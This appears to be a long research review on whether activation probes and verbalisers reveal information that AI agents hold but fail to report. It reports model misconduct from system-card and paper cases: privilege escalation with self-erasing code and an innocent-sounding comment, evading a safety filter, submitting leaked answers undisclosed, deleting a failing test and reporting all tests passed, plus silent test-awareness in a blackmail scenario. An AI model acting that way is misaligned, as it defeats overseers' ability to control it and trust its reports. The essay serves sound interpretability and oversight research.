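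The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could also add its own inferences to whatever the activation contains, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

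In one test case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions of its activations referred to incorrectness and deception, but only at the token where it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's computation suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's. This is a single transcript, and the answer was right, but it shows how a model can omit a surprising tool output from its report without weighing whether to mention it.

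The researchers can also test whether a model uses the information in a description of its activations. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that it was using the information about the reward. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

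### An unspoken belief about being tested

These descriptions provide the most evidence on whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' transcript, Opus 4.6 declines to do so and never mentions in its reasoning text that this might be a test. Yet one description of its activations reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

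To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model did not mention a test in any transcript. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

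No one can check these results against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have. They strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and awareness fell or stayed the same on each. These checks support a connection between the measure and the belief, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time. The judge also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known programming benchmark. A model could recognise that format without concluding anything about its own situation.

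On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 said it might be in a test more often than the descriptions of its activations revealed that idea. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response that runs to thousands, and even those for tokens right next to the model's remark didn't mention it. An auditor could easily miss a lost invoice export in the same way, by reading descriptions of the wrong few tokens in a long run.

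Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose not to rely on asking Opus 4.6 whether it was being tested, because a question lets the model combine clues that it had not combined before. Asking SEAM's agents whether an order should go ahead raises a similar problem. They expect the verbaliser to do less of this combining, since it receives only one activation. But without the question, their results show only that the model did not volunteer the belief that it was being tested, not whether asking would have elicited it.

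### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes how Anthropic applied these methods to real misbehaviour. Anthropic used an earlier version of the verbaliser together with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector into components called features. Researchers name each feature after the kind of text on which it is most active, such as text about concealment. All the cases come from versions of the model before the final one, and clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million programming transcripts.

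In one cover-up, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While it ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The comment would be a plausible explanation on its own, so the readouts add important information.

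In another case, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source, and chose a margin of error to look, in the words of its reasoning text, "tight but not implausibly tight". The features confirm what that text already showed, and the case is a disclosure failure of the same kind as case A.

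Anthropic concludes that the model was aware of deceiving, even where its outputs and reasoning text left this unclear. Other examples in the same document show why a feature's name can't settle whether the model had such awareness. In one training task, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, although this was a valid solution. In another, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a forbidden setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, while the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features tracked the evasion, but not any judgement that it was wrong.

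At least one of these features affects the model's behavior. In a session where the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials, Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, and the model often stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the model search memory less, because it kept to ordinary methods and never considered looking there. Anthropic did not run this test on the concealment features in the two cover-ups. It also does not report how often those features are active in harmless sessions, so there is no measure comparable to an AUROC.

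In the case most like the invoice export, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test that had been passing, and the model deleted the file containing that test. In its final report, it said that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions just after the deletion included "concern about deletion consequences and grading". Similar descriptions appeared at about a tenth of the tokens, but the model never wrote about grading.

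The model discussed the deletion openly in the transcript, arguing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It did not mention a worry about how someone would grade it, and whether the model had this worry is uncertain. Anthropic found no matching feature with the sparse autoencoder, which it attributes to the method's limits. The task's instructions also mentioned rewards, so the verbaliser could have been elaborating on them. Anthropic didn't test whether the worry influenced the model's actions.

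Anthropic also studied destructive actions more generally, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. It cut transcripts off just before the damage and had the model continue many times, to find out which internal states made the action more likely. That work explains why a model does damage but doesn't cover what it registers or reports afterwards. To produce an instance of case D, researchers would have to let an agent cause the damage, take a readout from the steps that follow, and then ask the agent what it had lost, and none of these experiments did all three.

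## Does a successful readout show that the model has the information?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment on the invoice clean-up. Across many runs, a probe signals the loss with an AUROC of 0.95, and the agent denies the loss every time. It would be tempting to say that the agent has the information and is keeping it back. But "has the information" could mean any of four things, and a high probe score is much better evidence for some of them than for others:

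- The information is in the input. The agent's context contains the deletion command and the words "0 invoices found", and a careful reader could work out from them what happened.
- The information is decodable from the activations.
- The model uses the information when it chooses what to do.
- The model represents the loss as a fact about the world. Some state inside it stands for the invoices being gone, and that state would be mistaken if they were still there.

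### Why decodability is cheap

A model computes its activations from the text in its context, and the same text gives the same activations. Write X for the text, h(X) for the activations and Y for whether the run contains damage. Then

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, calculation can lose information about the damage but can't add any. The model's weights contain general knowledge, such as what a deletion command does, but they are the same in every run, so they can't distinguish a damaged run from a harmless one by themselves. If a command destroyed the invoices and nothing in the context indicated it, a readout could only guess from how often such commands do harm.

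In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved, assuming only that no two sentences produce identical activations, that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, an auditor could in principle work out from the transcript anything about the damage that a probe recovers when it detects the lost invoices. Pimentel and colleagues suggested that probing may not be well grounded, and that researchers need a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

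Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. Usable information counts only what a limited reader can extract. It requires first choosing a class V of prediction methods, such as all linear probes, and then computing

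I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any method in the class can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the true answer. If half the runs contain damage, the best method without X assigns a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit per run. If the best linear probe gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 every time, its penalty is about 0.15 bits per run, so the activations contain about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information per run.

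Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as it does when someone decrypts a message. A model's layers could do something similar by combining the deletion command and "0 invoices found" in a single vector, where a weighted sum can pick out the combination. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is in a form the probe can use, but not that the model put it in that form, since the input may have been usable already. In the arithmetic experiment by Goel and colleagues, a probe on averaged vectors scored about 0.91 even before the first layer. *Conditional probing* (2021) deals with this by measuring how much usable information the activations add beyond a baseline, for which the input layer is a natural choice.

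A probe can also separate runs by labels unrelated to their activations if each run has more activations than there are runs. Suppose an auditor has 1,400 runs and records 4,096 activations from each, the number per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe separates the runs perfectly if it has weights w and a number b that make w·h + b equal to 1 for every run labelled as damaged and −1 for every other run. That gives 1,400 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which always have a solution if the points are in general position, a condition that rules out coincidences such as three points lying on one line. A solution then exists for each of the roughly 10^421 ways to label the runs, including labels chosen by coin toss. Similarly, a line on a sheet of paper can separate three points however they are labelled, provided they don't all lie on one line, but it can't do this for four points.

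A perfect score on the training runs therefore doesn't show that the model has the information. The coin-toss probe would do no better than chance on new runs, so auditors test probes on runs they held back from training.

Testing on held-back runs doesn't expose every kind of memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recover parts of speech from the early language model ELMo. They also made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Since the same words appear in the test sentences, the memorised labels work there too. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang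 call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

For agents, a control task would have to target whatever the probe might memorise, such as folder names or progress through the run. Evidence of damage can appear only after the agent has acted, so a probe could score well partly by recognising late steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position and training a second set of probes on them. The probes trained on the true labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting something besides position.

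### What else a readout may be picking up

A probe can succeed by picking up words that give the answer away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and reasoning text, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. On models they had trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it, the probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

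These results are bad news for anyone hoping to find cases C and D with a probe. If the training runs include many agents that mention the damage in their reasoning text, as in case A, the probe may learn to detect the mention and then miss the silent agents. It could also raise an alarm for the wrong reason, by responding to "0 invoices found" wherever those words occur. An auditor could check this with runs in which the command prints the same words because the server never held any invoices. (The low scores on the specially trained models are harder to interpret, because training a model not to mention a behaviour may also change how it encodes it.)

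Ordinary typos can also make a probe miss what it would otherwise detect. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then made about three small changes per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 85.4% of the altered malicious messages, down from 97.4% before the changes. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so an auditor who looked at nothing else would have missed the problem.

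According to an automated check, the typos preserved the meaning of about 95% of messages, and the model usually responded much as before. The probe's output had changed although the model's understanding apparently hadn't. David and colleagues traced this to the position of the readout. A typo turns the activation vector at the affected token by 43–56 degrees, but most of the effect is gone ten tokens later. When they added a short fixed phrase after the message and took the readout there, they recovered 95% of the lost detections, so the information was still available a few tokens later. Their probes did much worse on data from sources left out of training, even without typos, with AUROCs of 0.81–0.92.

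Readouts that produce words can also contain the describing system's own inferences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as both the model under study and the describing system, the better method answered 64% correctly. Llama 3 also answered 64% correctly when it received only the original text and no activations.

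They then trained the describing system on facts about made-up people that the studied model had never encountered. If the descriptions came from the activations, they should have contained none of these facts. But the two methods named the right attribute 37% and 27% of the time on average, about as often as when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses, but the methods couldn't be used to tell whether a fact came from the studied model or the describing system.

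The same doubt applies to natural language autoencoders, although Li and colleagues didn't test them and they are trained differently. An activation might contain "deleted a folder" and "0 invoices found" as unrelated items. The system that describes the activation could connect them and write that the agent has destroyed the invoices, even though the agent never reached that conclusion.

### The argument from brain decoding

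Neuroscientists debated this question before AI researchers did. They train classifiers on brain scans much as auditors train probes on activations, and they often infer that a brain region represents whatever the classifier can recover from it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

They first lay out the argument for it. Brain activity that differs between two conditions contains information about them. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, it must have some way of decoding that pattern. Neurons plausibly do this by adding up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can recover the information, the brain probably can too.

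Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier uses whatever distinguishes the conditions, and the brain may not rely on the same thing. The primary visual cortex encodes the orientation of lines in columns of cells one or two millimetres wide. A scanner averages over cubes more than two millimetres across, which should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can still recover the orientation from scans. Researchers have at least three competing explanations for this. A high score also doesn't show where the brain represents the information. Most cells in an area called MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to it, but in one experiment the classifier was 86% accurate on the primary visual cortex and only 65% on MT+. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent either, because scans have failed to reveal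 face identity in regions where recordings from single cells show it clearly.

The best defense of probes is that language models don't have most of these problems. Researchers can record every activation exactly, rather than inferring it from blood flow. They also know from the architecture that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the same vector that the probe receives, whereas a similar claim about brains would be a guess about biology. The next layer could therefore pick up in one step anything that a linear probe can recover. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) defend the use of decoders on brains on similar but more modest grounds, as a partial view of what information is encoded and in what format.

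A successful readout shows that the information is available to the model, but this doesn't mean the model uses it. Each layer computes a fixed set of weighted sums of its inputs, and the weighted sum that the probe found may not be one of them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example in small models that process sequences of brackets. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nesting structure, and which bracket had most recently been opened. Removing the depth and distance information had almost no effect on the models' performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked attention to the most recently opened bracket.

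### Removing information to see whether the model uses it

In the simplest test of use, researchers take the direction that a probe has found, delete it from the activations while the model is running, and watch what the model does. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

After this edit, the probe's weighted sum is always zero. If the agent in case C then stopped avoiding invoices, that would seem to show that it had been using the information, and if it kept avoiding them, that it hadn't.

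*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting what a probe reads and measuring the model's performance doesn't establish whether the information is gone or whether the model was using it. Suppose a model stores the same fact twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe relies on the first copy. Deleting that copy gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the edited activations recovers y from the second copy. If the model relies on the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it relies on the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it was using the information.

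Real models behaved this way too. In each case Jiang checked, in small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets, a new probe matched the old one's accuracy after the edit. Jiang therefore recommends deleting one direction after another until no linear probe can beat chance, and comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Under this stricter test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the representations involved had looked unused when only one direction was deleted. Even this test can miss information that a model stores in a form no linear probe can recover.

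### How a model detects its own errors

The most informative test of this kind bears closely on what an agent can admit. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and had it state its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They then let it answer again. The model's first answers were 75.5% correct. When asked to check them, it approved 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones.

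The signal that interested the researchers appears at the line break just after the answer, before the instruction to check it. A model's activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the instruction can't have produced the signal. In SEAM, by contrast, the question put to the agents may have prompted them to recognise the danger. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its answer in the second prompt, so the signal may not have been present when the model first answered.

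A probe at the line break predicted the model's verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The best predictor based on outward behaviour combined the model's stated confidence, the probability it had assigned to the answer and whether the answer was correct, and it scored 0.908. The gap was much larger for wrong answers alone (0.958 against 0.715). Stated confidence seems to reflect only part of the information in the activations. Simple features of the text, such as its words and length, scored 0.564, so they don't explain the probe's score.

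Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model uses the signal by taking 1,000 questions and replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so that the model could no longer tell what it was checking. Its d′, a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no separation. They then restored the original activations at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the line break brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Restoring either of two later positions had no effect, although probes could also predict the verdict from the activations there.

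In the reverse experiment, replacing the activations at the line break with an average while leaving the answer intact had no effect in any layer, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. In layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when only that token was disrupted and 0.31 when the line break was disrupted too. Researchers who had only removed the signal at the line break would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer, showed the same pattern.

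The restoring experiment puts back everything at the line break, which may include what the answer was as well as any evaluation of it. It therefore shows that this position contains enough for the model to judge the answer, but not that the model does so using the direction the probe found.

The probe was also predicting the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct. For most of the wrong answers that the model approved, the probe correctly predicted approval. These results are therefore closer to case B than to case D, because a signal is present before the question and the question elicits it. They support the possibility that an agent that reports damage when asked had registered it beforehand. One result does go beyond the model's verdicts. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would be successful with an AUROC of 0.614, while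 nothing in the model's behaviour did better than about chance. This signal is faint, and the causal experiments didn't test whether the model uses it.

### What a passed test leaves open

If a careful removal test succeeds in case C and the agent stops avoiding invoices, the model was using the information to choose its steps. It may still have been unable to use that information for anything else, such as answering a question about lost files. The edit could also have worked through a pathway that is normally dormant. As Jiang notes, Makelov and colleagues found in 2024 that interventions can do this, making it look as though the model had been using a feature when it hadn't.

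It would also be unclear what the information was about, since the direction might represent "I destroyed the only copy of the invoices" or merely "commands about invoices fail here". Either would make an agent avoid invoices, and removing either would stop the avoidance.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry the information, the system must use it for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the last requirement, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain why a system fails. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats that requirement as redundant for its own purposes.

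Researchers could test a probe by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that data has been lost. They could give it a server on which a fault makes the invoice program print "0 invoices found" while the export is safe in another folder. If the agent mistakenly represents the export as lost, the probe should signal a loss and the agent should avoid invoices. When the agent later lists the other folder and sees the export, both the signal and the avoidance should disappear, even though "0 invoices found" is still in its context. If the probe kept signalling a loss while the agent went back to working with the invoices, it would probably be detecting those words.

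## What keeps information in the activations out of the report?

If the probe in case D passed that test and the agent still denied that anything was missing, any of several different faults inside the model could have produced the denial. Calling it a disclosure failure suggests that the agent had something to tell and held it back, which may not be what happened.

Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early attempt to sort such faults in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They tested whether a language model treats a statement as true both by asking it and by probing its activations. Probes tended to be more accurate, and some researchers had concluded that models lie. Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements between the two methods into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In many cases the probes did better only because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions,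 and in others the two methods did well on different questions, neither of which looks much like lying. More recent experiments try to find where in the model the information gets lost.

### Information that never reaches the answer

Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between positions in the text. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. When the user asks about missing files, one head might copy information from the deletion command while the heads that most influence the answer copy from other tokens. The information about the deletion would then be in the activations as the model writes its answer, without affecting what the answer says.

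Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for a fault of this kind. They gave models transcripts of agent teams failing at a task and asked which step caused the failure. The transcripts come from Who&When, a public benchmark that records the earliest step whose error made the run fail. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

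Seven small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, did badly at finding the failing step in a transcript. Zheng and colleagues tried showing them the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, and having them name the responsible agent before the step. With the best of these prompts, Qwen 7B found the right step in 14.3% of the short transcripts, compared with about 11% for picking one of nine steps at random. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each step to separate failing steps from the others. Choosing the step with the highest probe score was right in 47.6% of the short transcripts.

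To get this information into the answer, they used a procedure they call grafting:

1. On training transcripts, they look for "locator" heads, which give most of their attention to the failing step when the model is about to answer.
2. They look for "writer" heads, which do most to raise the score of whatever step number the model gives, right or wrong.
3. On a new transcript, up to five locator heads vote for the step that each attends to most.
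4. The researchers work out which change to the writer heads would raise the score of the winning step's number, and add that change while the model is running.

| Share of failing steps found | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best prompt | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, grafting | 30.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only | 52.4% | 35.7% |
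| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Zheng and colleagues call the probe's lead over the prompted models a "knows-but-won't-say gap". But the probe was trained on transcripts with the failing step marked, while the prompted models had no such examples. Some of the lead may come from what the probe learned about the benchmark, such as where in a run the failing step tends to occur. A fairer comparison would give the models the same training examples.

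The test sets also look small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, so there were probably 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. If so, grafting improved the result on the long ones by a single transcript.

Grafting is also weaker evidence of a missing connection than it seems. The vote takes place outside the model, and a strong enough push on the writer heads would presumably make the model name any step. The improvement shows that the locator heads' attention is informative, but not that the model had reached a conclusion it couldn't express.

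With only a prompt, the larger models in the table found about as many failing steps in the short transcripts as the probe found from Qwen 7B's activations, and more in the long ones. Larger models may be better at reporting the errors they locate internally, or they may be better at locating errors in the first place. The study didn't probe the larger models, so it can't separate these explanations.

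The models in these failures gave wrong answers, so "did not disclose" is a poor description. An agent with this fault would deny losing the export because the components that produce its answer never received the information, so honesty training would have no withheld statement to bring out.

### A threshold that is too high

The information may also reach the answer and still be too weak to change it. Signal detection theory describes this by separating the strength of the evidence from the threshold for acting on it. Suppose that each run produces a number x, the strength of the evidence in the activations that something was lost. In harmless runs, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In runs with damage, the curve has the same width and a mean of 2. The agent reports a loss whenever x is above a threshold t. Then

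share of damage reported = Φ(2 − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUROC compares two runs, and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent values of x. The AUROC doesn't depend on t, so a probe that recovers x scores 0.92 no matter how rarely the agent reports anything. The last two columns below assume that 10 of 1,000 runs contain damage.

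| Threshold | Damage reported | False-alarm rate | Losses reported, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 23 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

At a threshold of 3, the agent doesn't report about 84% of the damage it causes, though it reports most losses at a threshold of 1 with exactly the same evidence. An auditor with a probe could easily mistake the effect of the higher threshold for concealment. The higher threshold is not obviously a mistake, because at a threshold of 1 a user would receive about 19 false alarms for every real loss and might soon stop reading them.

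Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme example in Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. They gave it 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion, and had it answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others contained one edit that made them invalid, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, but probes of its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument they weren't trained on.

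The researchers also examined the model's output scores, which requires access to its probabilities but not its activations. They calculated a margin by subtracting the score for NO from the score for YES. The margin was usually lower when the conclusion was invalid, and by itself it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But it never fell below zero, so the model always answered YES. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Most of what the probe detected had therefore reached the output scores, but a badly placed threshold kept it from changing the answer.

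Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0% on forms of argument that the researchers had not used to choose the number. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The examples worked in largely the same way, since they moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and mostly preserved the order of the problems. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, presumably because the model worked out more.

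The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model and only about 0.01 in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That is a broad conclusion to draw from artificial problems and models no larger than 8 billion parameters. A probe also scored 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusions, so part of the signal had nothing to do with logic. Some of the edited sentences evidently sounded implausible on their own.

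Comparing the probe with the margin is still a useful test. If the margin separates the cases well, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe does, the information isn't reaching the output scores. If neither does, there may be nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues tried this on a task where the model had to follow directions across a grid and judge whether a stated end point was right. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model had hardly worked out the answer at all. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out something that its output scores mostly didn't reflect.

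An auditor could apply the test to case D by ending many damaged and harmless runs with the same question, "Is anything missing? Answer YES or NO", and comparing the margins. The experiments on wrong tool calls and planted arithmetic errors included no such comparison, so some of the gaps found in them may be threshold problems. But the test requires asking a question, which could itself prompt the recognition, as in SEAM. It is also harder to apply to an unprompted final message, where no single token determines whether the agent mentions the loss.

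"Did not disclose" is a fairer description here than when a connection is missing, because the information has reached the output and a different prompt can get the model to report it. But a model that answers YES 1,200 times in a row isn't choosing what to reveal. Training on human preferences didn't teach it to hide anything either, since Villuri and colleagues found the same bias in the version from before that training.

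### Signals that fade before the last layer

Information that is strong in the middle of the network can also be weak by the end. The best evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. Because they added the information themselves, they don't need a probe to show that it is present.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added one of these patterns to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They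 never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The models usually missed or denied the injection. Sometimes the denial showed the injection's influence. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure, but adds that the model may have registered the injection while something else, such as a tendency to refuse, masked it.

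In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for such masking in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of a conversation, removed it, and only then asked about it, so the model had to rely on traces in its stored activations. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

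Pearson-Vogel and colleagues traced the signal through the layers using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word scores as if that layer were the last. Evidence of the injection appeared at about layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60, but then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest three possible reasons, none of which they tested. Training on human feedback may penalise claims to unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the text that models learn from, or the question may be so strange that the model falls back on "no".

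The effect of the prompt is also less consistent than it appears from the headline figures. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked about as well as the explanation did, and this vague question worked best with a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of Gemma 3 27B's default denial to features in its later layers, called gates, that push the model towards "No" unless an injection switches them off. When the researchers reset the gates to their levels without an injection, the model reported 10.1% of injections instead of 39.5%. But when they started the model's answer with an admission that it had detected a thought, it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time. Naming the concept may be simpler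 than noticing it, because adding a pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely anyway.

Training models to refuse requests appears to create a second obstacle. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in a model's activations that is most responsible for refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Both pairs of rates fit the signal-detection model if the two bell curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart and the threshold falls from about 3.0 to 1.5. The apparent fading of the signal may therefore be partly due to a threshold that is too high.

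Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. An injection might simply make "yes" more likely after any question, although Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost none on questions with obvious answers. But on questions that people commonly get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, an injection moved the answers by up to 25.8 percentage points. Shashwat Singh and colleagues have argued that models detect only that something is unusual, since they can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text.

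In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like access to internal states. Outsiders can't examine the most promising models directly, so he puts the burden of proof on the companies that can.

The invoice question doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because an agent can report the loss by making a statement about the server, without recognising anything about its own activations. The part that applies here is the narrower finding that information can be prominent in a late layer and nearly absent from the answer.

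Information may also go unreported because it appears too late in the layers to be used. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a model asked to locate an injection built up the correct answer gradually between layers 4 and 20, and that injections at layer 20 came too late for it to do so. Generating more tokens doesn't help much, because in a standard model each layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information that first appears in layer 50 is available to later tokens only above layer 50, unless the model writes it down. Once it is in the reasoning text, it enters at the first layer and every layer can use it. An agent that connects the folder to the invoices late in its layers, and doesn't write that down, may have few layers left to turn the connection into an admission.

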